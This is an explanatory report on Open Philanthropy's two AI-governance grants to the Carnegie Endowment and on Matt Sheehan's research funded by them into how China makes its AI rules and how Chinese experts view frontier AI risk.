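# Open Philanthropy's Grants to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for AI Governance

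## The two grants and what the public record says about them

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for research on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It recommended $597,717 in March 2022 and $443,732 in April 2025. Carnegie is a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. It is separate from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that is one of its largest donors. Both grants support a project under Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at Carnegie who studies how China develops and regulates AI.

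### The funder, and what "recommended" means

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a change it tied to its plan to advise many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. It made both AI grants to Carnegie before the name change.

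Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants because it generally does not pay them itself. According to its account of its grantmaking, a staff investigator usually works out a proposal with the would-be recipient, typically over one to three months, and writes up the case for it. Senior leaders discuss the write-up and decide. Open Philanthropy then sends a formal recommendation to an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own legal checks and sends the money. The partner can refuse, but over 99.5% of more than 3,500 recommendations ended in a grant, and most of the rest were cancelled at the recipient's request.

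The donor and its adviser are also closely linked. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Tuna chairs the board that governs the company where the grant investigators work, and Moskovitz sits on it. So Open Philanthropy in effect chose to back Sheehan's project.

The money very probably came from Good Ventures. The foundation lists both grants in its own database, and it explains in *How do we decide what to fund?* that grants it makes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation ($575 million in 2023) generally appear in both organisations' databases. Some doubt remains about which entity made the payments, since Open Philanthropy's partners also include donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a sponsoring charity holds and pays out on a donor's advice.

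### The terms of the AI grants

Open Philanthropy described the first grant in two sentences. It stated the amount, the two-year term and the subject, which was a research project on international AI governance led by Sheehan, and placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The date comes from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

The entry for the second grant, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*, is slightly more detailed. As before, Sheehan leads the project and the term is two years. The stated purpose is research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies". Frontier AI companies are those that build the most capable general-purpose models. According to the entry, the grant came through a request for proposals and followed the March 2022 support.

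The two grants total $1,041,449. Spread evenly over their terms, the first comes to about $299,000 a year and the second to about $222,000, roughly a quarter less. Each annual amount probably covers a researcher or two, with some travel and overheads. Counting from the award dates, the first term ended around March 2024 and the second runs to about April 2027, with a gap of about thirteen months between them in which no AI grant is listed. Carnegie may have stretched the first grant over the gap or used other donors' money, but the public record doesn't show which.

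Neither entry mentions China. The inference that the money paid for research on Chinese AI policy is based on Sheehan's speciality and publications. It is safe for the project as a whole, but weaker for any single paper.

### The request for proposals behind the second grant

Open Philanthropy rarely asked for formal proposals. Its investigators usually started with an hour-long phone call, and the first Carnegie grant presumably began that way. The second came from an open call. Berger (2025), the head of the organisation, described that call as the AI governance team's first request for proposals in the letter *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. The forum post *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* had appeared by 17 July 2024.

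The call covered six subjects: technical tools for governing AI, detailed proposals for government policy, the safety practices of frontier companies, cooperation between states, legal frameworks, and analysis of how advanced AI might arrive and what threats it might bring. Applicants could combine them, and the stated purpose of the Carnegie grant appears to combine cooperation between states with company safety practices. On international work, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* sought to improve "coordination and cooperation among key state actors". It excluded work that was not likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks from AI, such as the deliberate misuse of advanced systems or a loss of human control over them.

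Applicants began with a short expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy suggested should take no more than an hour. Those who got through wrote a full proposal, a matter of two to six hours, and could then enter an ordinary grant investigation. Staff weighed six things:

- whether the project had a plausible account of how it would make a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe (its "theory of change");
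- the applicant's track record;
- the applicant's strategic judgment;
- whether the applicant understood how the project could fail or do harm;
- cost-effectiveness;
- scale.

The first three counted most at the opening stage. For research projects, Open Philanthropy also preferred a leader with a record of good research, an established institution such as a think tank, and a question whose answer could matter for policy. Sheehan's project at Carnegie fits that description closely. Open Philanthropy preferred to give first-time recipients $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and preferred that other funders support smaller projects. Carnegie was not a first-time recipient, but its $222,000 a year is near the bottom of that range.

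On 16 October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that strong applications had overwhelmed its staff and that it was raising the bar instead of closing the call. Carnegie's application probably met the higher bar. The stages usually take roughly four to six months in total, so an application that led to an April 2025 award would have been submitted in late 2024. This estimate assumes that Carnegie went through every stage, but Coefficient Giving advised past recipients to talk first to their previous investigator, who might point them to a different process. The call closed on 25 January 2026.

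As of December 2026, no third AI grant to Carnegie is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and that the organisation might retire the database. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. More than twenty other philanthropists had asked to hear about grants from the AI governance call. If one of them paid for a later Carnegie project, the public listings would probably not show it.

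### Where the project sits inside Carnegie

In its entries for both grants, the funder names Sheehan and his project but no Carnegie programme. People often mistakenly describe the grants as support for Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program. A 2026 staff list on the page for Carnegie's China AI Initiative shows Sheehan as a senior fellow in the Asia Program and co-director of the initiative. The mistake is easy to make because Carnegie files the initiative under Technology and International Affairs, the two programmes share it, and the other co-director, Scott Singer, comes from the technology side. The list does not establish how Carnegie arranged the work in 2022. The funder also did not mention the initiative, so equating it with Sheehan's project is a further assumption.

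The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists donors with the programme that received each gift, but it includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures in any band, from $5,000 up to $2 million and above. This is probably because the list covers only cash received between 1 July 2023 and 30 June 2024. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's median time from the start of formal approval to payment was 25 days for American nonprofits outside universities. At a similar speed, the first grant would have reached Carnegie in the spring or summer of 2022, or in two instalments with the second in 2023, before the list begins. The second grant came long after the list ends. The omission therefore casts no real doubt on the grants, but the programme that received them remains unconfirmed by Carnegie.

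### How large the sums are

Open Philanthropy had funded Carnegie before on other subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — Work on India and China* describes a $100,000 grant made in March 2015, when the funder was still a joint venture. It wanted to begin learning about policy institutions abroad and expected to keep much of what it learned private. Open Philanthropy's *Chinese and Indian Perspectives on Biotech Security Risks* describes a larger grant, made in December 2017, for a study of how officials and experts in China and India saw the dangers of new biotechnology. Open Philanthropy also recommended funding for research on whether American investment in alternative proteins (substitutes for animal products) could improve national security.

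| Award date | Subject | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Work on India and China | $100,000 | 2 years | $50,000 |
| December 2017 | Biosecurity, China and India | $613,380 | 3 years | about $204,000 |
| Date not given | Alternative proteins | $322,000 | 18 months | about $215,000 |
| March 2022 | International AI governance | $597,717 | 2 years | about $299,000 |
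| April 2025 | International AI governance and frontier companies | $443,732 | 2 years | about $222,000 |

The five grants total $2,076,829, almost exactly half of it for AI. The biosecurity grant was the largest overall, but the first AI grant paid more per year.

These are modest amounts for Carnegie. Its operating expenses were $49.9 million in the year to June 2024, and one year of the first AI grant equals about 0.6% of that. The grants are even smaller compared with Open Philanthropy's biggest investment in AI policy research. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI and security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also lists two 2021 grants, of $8 million and $38.9 million. Everything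 Carnegie received for AI comes to about 1% of those three grants together. It would be unreasonable to expect comparable output from the Carnegie grants, because they paid for one person's line of research at an institution that was already a century old, while Open Philanthropy was building CSET as a new institution.

### What the funder left out

Open Philanthropy published no reasons, expected outputs or evaluation for either AI grant, so outsiders cannot check the results of Sheehan's project against what the funder hoped for. It had said more about an earlier biosecurity grant to Carnegie, which was nearly the same size as the first AI grant. There it named its investigator and gave three reasons: Carnegie's experts on weapons of mass destruction, the importance of engaging China and India on biotechnology, and Carnegie's centres in Beijing and Delhi. It also said its main doubt was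 whether a team with a record in nuclear policy could do biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy went further with its CSET grant, conceding that the grant might be premature or might do harm by attracting regulation too early.

The missing documents probably exist. Under the process Open Philanthropy described, someone would have written an internal case for each grant, and investigators commonly ask for progress reports about every six months, by phone or by form. Berger added that grantmaking staff practise forecasting the core outcomes of grants they approve and then track the forecasts. A renewal investigation looks mainly at what has happened since the previous grant. The second award is therefore some evidence that the funder thought well of the first, but the evidence is weak because the award came through an open call and at a lower annual rate. The lower rate could reflect a smaller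 request, other donors or a less favourable judgment.

### Linking a paper to the money

Without a list of outputs, the strongest evidence connecting these grants to a particular publication is a statement in the publication naming who funded it. If a paper has no such statement, the best available substitute is to check whether Sheehan is an author, the subject is AI governance, and the date falls within a grant's term or soon after it.

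Matching papers to grants can overstate or understate what the grants funded. Carnegie had other donors for its AI work, so a 2023 paper by Sheehan may have drawn on their money, Open Philanthropy's, or both. A research grant can also pay a salary for months before anything is published, and a think tank need not print a funding note on every article, so the absence of a paper or a funding note does not rule out a grant. A paper from mid-2022 may rest on work Sheehan did before the first award, and one from the thirteen months between the terms could be a late product of the first grant or have nothing to do with Open Philanthropy. The link to the grants is weaker still for papers by his colleagues in the China AI Initiative that he did not co-write, because both grants name only his project.

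Even an explicit acknowledgement shows only that the money contributed to a paper. Carnegie's budget is near $50 million a year, so Sheehan could plausibly have written the same paper with another donor's support.

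## 2022 to early 2024: how China makes its AI rules

During the first grant's two-year term, Sheehan published at least five pieces on how China regulates AI: three short articles between November 2022 and February 2023, and long papers in July 2023 and February 2024. Open Philanthropy's money probably contributed to this work, since all five pieces match the grant in author, subject and date. But none names a funder, and Sheehan's acknowledgments in the February 2024 paper thank three people for comments on a draft without mentioning a donor.

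Sheehan had also begun writing about these rules before the award. *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) appeared on 4 January 2022, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant. Carnegie files it with the three short pieces in the collection "Reverse Engineering Chinese AI Governance". So the grant most likely supported research that was already under way.

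### Three rules and a registry

The research focuses on three binding rules, all drafted by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) gives an overview of them, and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) examines the first two in detail.

| Subject of the rule | Draft | Final version | Issued by | Main requirements |
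|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | CAC and three other bodies | Promote approved content; let users switch recommendations off; avoid unreasonable price discrimination; protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | CAC and two ministries | Watermark generated content; visibly label anything that might mislead; remind users to get consent before altering a person's face or voice |
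| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | CAC and six other bodies | In the draft, training data and output both had to be "true and accurate"; the final version was milder |

Recommendation algorithms decide which posts, news stories or products a user sees. Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video, so the second rule technically covered chatbots. The CAC finished that rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials soon judged the rule inadequate, partly because they had designed it around faked images and video, and began drafting a third rule for much the same technology.

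All three rules use the algorithm registry, which the first rule created. Developers must file information in this government database about any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

The public part of the registry contains very little. When the CAC released the first thirty filings in August 2022, the entry for the trending list on Weibo, a social network, gave only a predictable description of the algorithm, which adds up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found more in the user manual, which companies could download from the registry's website. Its screenshots showed that developers must also name every dataset they trained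 on, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal data, and upload an assessment of the algorithm's security. The manual did not show what that assessment must contain. The registry apparently did not give the government direct access to companies' code, and Sheehan and Du corrected the common belief abroad that it did.

By 2024 the registry had become much more demanding. Regulators would not accept a filing until the generative model satisfied them, so registration worked much like a licence. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed tests requiring less than 4% objectionable material in each training dataset and acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a newsletter article based on interviews from April to June 2024, describes poorly formalised procedures that kept changing, and some of its sources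 contradicted one another. The article's description fits Sheehan's account, though he had commented on a draft.

The registry is probably the idea in this work most transferable to other countries. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) compares "horizontal" regulation, where one law covers most uses of AI, with "vertical" regulation, where each rule covers a particular application. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, was mainly horizontal. It set four levels of risk and left the detail to technical standards. China's rules were mainly vertical, but the registry applied across them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan recommend mixing the two approaches, because a single law cannot be specific enough for every use and many separate rules are expensive to comply with.

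### Working backwards from a rule

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. It has roughly four steps:

1. Take the finished rule and split it into its terms, concepts and requirements.
2. Look for the earliest appearances of each one, in state-run newspapers, party documents and older rules.
3. Work out who raised the idea, who changed it and which office wrote it into law.
4. Where possible, ask people who took part.

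He sorts what he finds into a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, while economic and political conditions limit the possible responses.
- **Xi Jinping and party ideology.** The president's priorities and the Communist Party's outlook determine what counts as a problem. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules personally.
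- **The "world of ideas".** Academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions.
- **The bureaucracy.** Ministries and party bodies draft the text and bargain over it.

Sheehan stresses that ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Most activity on AI had so far taken place in the last two.

One of the word searches was for "algorithmic recommendation." Between 2014 and 2016 the phrase appeared in state media only once every couple of months, usually in passing. The number of articles then rose, and many attacked Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao's founder had told a business magazine in December 2016 that the app needed no editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal that month and three critical articles on consecutive days in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC had app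 stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan concludes from this sequence that the first rule began with the party's fear of losing control over which news people see. The evidence is good, because the newspaper voiced the same concern years before the rule.

Fear of losing control over the news explains only part of the final texts. Sheehan's two most detailed examples are a provision and a term that came from outside the CAC's usual concerns.

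### Article 20: from sociology to labour protection

Article 20 of the recommendation rule requires platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns, and to improve the algorithms that set orders, pay and schedules. This is an unusual subject for an internet censor to regulate. Sheehan and Du first traced the article's origins in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022), and Sheehan expanded the account in the February 2024 paper.

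Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled about 98% of Chinese food delivery, an industry with some 6 million drivers. Their algorithms set routes, deadlines and pay, and competition shortened the deadlines. Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying the drivers, drawing partly on American research about algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their work and dozens of interviews in a long exposé of drivers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines. The article had more than 3 million views on Weibo within a month.

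The companies responded the next day. Meituan gave drivers eight minutes of flexible time, and Ele.me let customers agree to wait five minutes longer. State media kept criticising both companies. The timing helped, since the government was about to begin a broad campaign against large technology companies. The drivers' treatment also conflicted with Xi's "common prosperity" drive to reduce inequality.

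In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, including the CAC, told platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The CAC's draft rule followed in August and included a clause on workers that became Article 20. Sheehan discusses the article alongside changes between the draft and the final version, but by his own chronology the clause was already in the draft, so the CAC must have added it earlier, at a stage outsiders could not observe.

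The best evidence for the link comes from Sheehan's interviews with advisers who had helped with the drafting. They told him that the exposé and the outcry had led to the clause. He does not name them or say how many there were, and advisers may want to present a regulator as responsive to the public. Still, they were in a position to know, and the CAC had no obvious reason of its own to write labour rules.

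It is harder to say how much the article mattered compared with other pressures. Driver strikes had been increasing before it appeared, and in January 2021 a driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages. The State Council's statement also came a month before the CAC's draft, so the CAC may partly have been following instructions. Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants* describes further guidelines on platform workers that about a dozen ministries and commissions issued that same July. Some labour protection would probably have come without the article, though perhaps later or in a different rule.

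The platforms adjusted. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan stated in its registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and shows the longest. Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling, and he does not claim that drivers' lives improved. According to The Next Web, later Chinese rules go further by making the algorithm a subject of collective bargaining, which suggests that officials did not think the earlier measures had solved the problem.

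### "Deep synthesis": from a Tencent report into law

The second example starts with deepfakes, realistic fake images or sound made with AI. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a television drama, and the video went viral. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on using technology to fabricate a person's likeness. After a face-swapping app called Zao caused another outcry that August, the CAC quickly issued a rule on online audio and video that required labels on deepfakes. By early 2020 stricter regulation was clearly coming.

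Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat as well as large games and film businesses, had much to lose from a harsh rule. Its in-house think tank published a report on AI-generated content in May 2020. The think tank called "deepfake" an unscientific label that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. It acknowledged the risks of fraud and misinformation but urged the government not to rush.

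Sheehan searched Chinese state media and found no use of "deep synthesis" before the report. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee was still calling for action on "deepfakes". The new term then spread gradually, and in January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft. The word "deepfake" does not appear in the rule, only in an article the CAC published alongside it.

This sequence makes it likely that the term came from Tencent, but Sheehan calls how it reached the drafters "a mystery". Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked up a phrase that was already in use. There is no testimony from a drafter to settle the question, as there is for Article 20. Sheehan's detailed account is more cautious than his summaries, and is the better version. In the July 2023 paper he wrote that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term, and in the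 summary of the 2024 paper he credits companies with "successfully nudging regulators".

It is also unclear whether Tencent benefited. Its report described many harmless uses of AI, such as generating text and enhancing images, and the final rule covered those too. Sheehan suggests that the company may have helped produce a milder rule with a much wider scope, but he adds that regulators may have already planned the wider scope.

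### What the funnel can and cannot explain

The registry's origins are even less certain. Sheehan describes several possible influences, any of which could have been enough, and does not choose between them. A Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Years later, during the CAC's consultations, an expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies use. China had also long required people to register things, from construction projects to websites.

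The method also has a more general weakness because it begins with ideas that succeeded. A researcher who starts from the final text will find the exposé that led to Article 20, but not the exposés that didn't affect the rules. The papers therefore show that journalists, academics and companies can influence a Chinese AI rule, but they can't show how often this happens. That matters because Sheehan also wanted the funnel to help predict new rules. The model would also fit almost any history if ideas can pass through its layers in any order.

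Few writers seem to have criticized the funnel in print. Later writers have mostly used the papers as a source of facts. In a scholarly article on the generative AI rules, for example, Zou and Zhang quote Sheehan's statement that China was the first country with detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI.

### The softer generative AI rules and the missing third paper

The July 2023 paper was out of date within days, when the government published its final rules on generative AI. Sheehan had described the CAC's April draft, which required the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. He called this a potentially impossible standard. He also noted that Chinese scholars and companies were debating how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry, but he did not predict the outcome. Carnegie later added a note to the paper that the final rules were "significantly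 less restrictive".

He had promised to cover that debate in the third and last paper of the series, and repeated the promise in February 2024, but no paper labelled as the third appears to have come out. Singer and Sheehan covered much of the planned paper's subject in a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, about sixteen months after the first grant's term ended. They report that scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, that Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and that the final text included many of the experts' suggestions.

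The 2025 paper also changes the explanation, describing Chinese AI policy as a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak and need growth. In early 2023 they had reason to feel weak. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips, and economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022. The funnel's first layer can include all these conditions, but the funnel doesn't specify how they affect the result. The cyclical model does, so it is easier to test, but it explains less about where a particular clause comes from.

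### The forecasts, checked against events to late 2026

Sheehan's clearest forecast was about a national AI law. In June 2023, the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft that year. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision, which implies a finished law by about mid-2026. He noted that there were no firm deadlines.

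China still had no comprehensive AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported that the government would speed up work on one. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had described the same intention in July. The legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization at the close of its session on 6 November, as People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, but the agreement does not regulate AI within China.

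The forecast was wrong on timing, though a law may still come. Sheehan had based it largely on China's internet regulation, in which years of narrow rules preceded the broad Cybersecurity Law of 2017. Singer and Sheehan later attributed the delay to the same push for growth that softened the generative AI rules.

His second forecast, that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, was partly right. In the 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan describe the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, as a challenger to the CAC's dominance. The NDRC signed the final generative AI rules second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures is a sign of rank in the Chinese system. The November 2026 news about AI legislation also came from an NDRC press conference. But the CAC kept its hold on content rules, and it lost ground mainly because leaders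 wanted growth, which was not the reason Sheehan had given. Much of this evidence comes from Sheehan's own later work, so it is not an independent test.

Sheehan was less accurate about the Ministry of Science and Technology, which he thought might gain influence as regulators turned to how developers train models. The ministry had led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020 and then fallen behind the CAC. In the 2025 account, the NDRC is the agency that gained influence after ChatGPT. Sheehan had left the NDRC out of his July 2023 survey of the important ministries. He still didn't mention it in February 2024, seven months after it signed the generative AI rules, and he still named the science ministry as a possible future leader.

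## 2024 to 2026: Chinese views of frontier AI risk

The rules that Sheehan studied under the first grant mostly concern what people see online. From August 2024 he wrote more about whether Chinese scientists and officials fear catastrophes from frontier AI, such as systems escaping human control or terrorists using them to build weapons. American policy depends partly on the answer. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people concerned with AI safety argue that the United States needs to slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't.

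### Worried scientists and a vague party document

Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that there was "mounting evidence" that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks. He described the concern as starting among elite scientists and then gaining some ground with senior policymakers.

There is strong evidence that some leading Chinese scientists worry about catastrophic AI risk. Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and has lectured the party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans. He and his co-authors expected catastrophe unless developers took countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, joined leading Western researchers in warning of human extinction. So did Xue Lan, who chaired an advisory committee at the science ministry.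 Sheehan argues that such people carry more weight than their American peers because academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies.

The evidence about officials' views is thinner. In 2021 Xue's committee called for AI to always remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated this in almost the same words in 2023. In July 2024 the party leadership used its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, to call for an oversight system for AI safety. The plenum's decision didn't define the risks, so Sheehan inferred them from where the AI safety clause appears. It comes after food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. He concluded that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public.

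That is a sensible reading, but it doesn't show that the leadership feared losing control of AI. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms instead. The commentary closest to Western concerns was an opinion piece in the People's Daily. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) later identified the piece's author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province.

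Sheehan had many reservations of his own. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI *anquan* may refer to extreme risks, hacking or political censorship. China may have signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on frontier risks, mainly to avoid exclusion from international talks. Leading Chinese AI companies had published relatively little safety research, and China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI's risks. Sheehan called the official evidence a "mixed picture" and thought binding agreements unlikely, though he saw room for narrow technical cooperation. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to share technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

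The article appeared about five months after the first grant's nominal end and eight months before the second award. It lists no funder, and it is unknown whether Carnegie extended the first grant, so the evidence that Open Philanthropy funded the article is weaker than for the earlier papers.

### A safety institute without its own staff

Sheehan had suggested watching whether China created an equivalent of the AI safety institutes, which the British and American governments announced in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an international summit in Paris. It has eight founding members:

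- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- two bodies linked to the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT);
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

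DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is notably absent from the association. That institute's director, Zeng Yi, is still connected to the association through his post at the Institute of Automation.

CnAISDA differs greatly from the British institute, which tests models itself and began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association does not. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had separate staff, research teams or a budget. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly announced the association, said it had government support but did not make clear which ministry provided it. The association's name also varies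 with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. They conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and they think the government backed it primarily to take part in global discussions. They also believe that the experts behind it are sincerely worried about catastrophe and won a significant victory by creating it. It was still unclear to them whether that victory would change policy inside China.

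At a Politburo study session in April 2025, leaders discussed "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. CnAISDA may have influenced them, but the timing alone can't establish that. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed a Chinese version of the safety commitments that international developers had made in Seoul, which is better evidence that safety ideas can spread between countries without a treaty.

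CnAISDA was still mostly a forum in July 2026, when it held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. At the workshop, Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress in testing frontier models, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The institute described the association as a platform for dialogue with foreign safety bodies and said it would continue research on evaluations.

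The 2025 paper is only loosely connected to the grants. It is a product of the China AI Initiative, but there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy's money paid for it. Sheehan is not an author but is one of six people thanked for comments in the acknowledgments, which do not name a funder. One author, Guest, worked at a different organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as its *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* confirms. The paper came out only about two months after the second award, so much of the interviewing probably happened before then.

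### From a list of risks to binding rules

Several pieces that Sheehan co-wrote after the second award are more clearly linked to the grant, since they match its leader, subject and term. But the October 2025 article on China's safety framework names no funder, and the acknowledgments of the February 2026 article on AI companions mention only the use of language models for editing.

Two bodies under the CAC released the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework, which covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

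Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compared it with the previous year's version. They found much more on severe risks:

- **Weapons.** The drafters feared that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data.
- **Loss of control.** Humans should keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.
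- **Open models.** Criminals could adapt freely downloadable models, and a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. The countermeasure was only to strengthen assessment, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

The new version also contained a starker passage on falling demand for labour. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that fear of unemployment has since spread from the public to policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The party also worries about the public's anxiety itself.

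The framework matters because its contents can quickly become binding. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the framework's first version. Rules and a technical standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

Framework 2.0 listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk, and in late December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI companions. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes requirements for companies to watch for emotional dependence, remind users to take breaks and hand a conversation to a human if someone clearly raises self-harm. Companies would also need each user's separate consent before training on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan expected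 the CAC to soften or drop the consent requirement because almost all Chinese developers train on such data.

The draft's definition could have covered nearly every chatbot, and Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC was unlikely to want that. They describe a possible solution from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, in which the rules would cover an exchange that met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results change its answers, and it replies in a structured empathetic style.

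Five agencies, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the final rules on 10 April 2026 and gave companies until 15 July to comply, according to the newsletter article *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend*. The definition it quotes includes the word "sustained", which was not in Singer and Sheehan's translation of the draft. That suggests a narrower scope, as the two had expected.

A risk in the framework became the subject of a binding rule within seven months, which supports Sheehan and Singer's view of the framework as a guide to future regulation. But the companion rules extend China's long-standing restrictions on children's gaming and internet use, so they are poor evidence that officials would accept similar trade-offs to prevent a loss of control over AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more cautious about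 the experts' role, suggesting that academic debates have limited influence on policy. It says the CAC uses the annual framework partly to keep its own influence while the government avoids new binding laws.

### Little published work on frontier companies

The second grant's stated purpose includes research on frontier AI companies, but most of the published work is about government. Neither Carnegie's featured publications for the initiative nor Sheehan's list of his work includes a study devoted to the companies' safety practices. The articles do contain some observations about the companies, such as the scarcity of published safety research and their reliance on user data. Both lists are selective and the grant is still running, so other work on the companies may be unlisted, unpublished or still to come.

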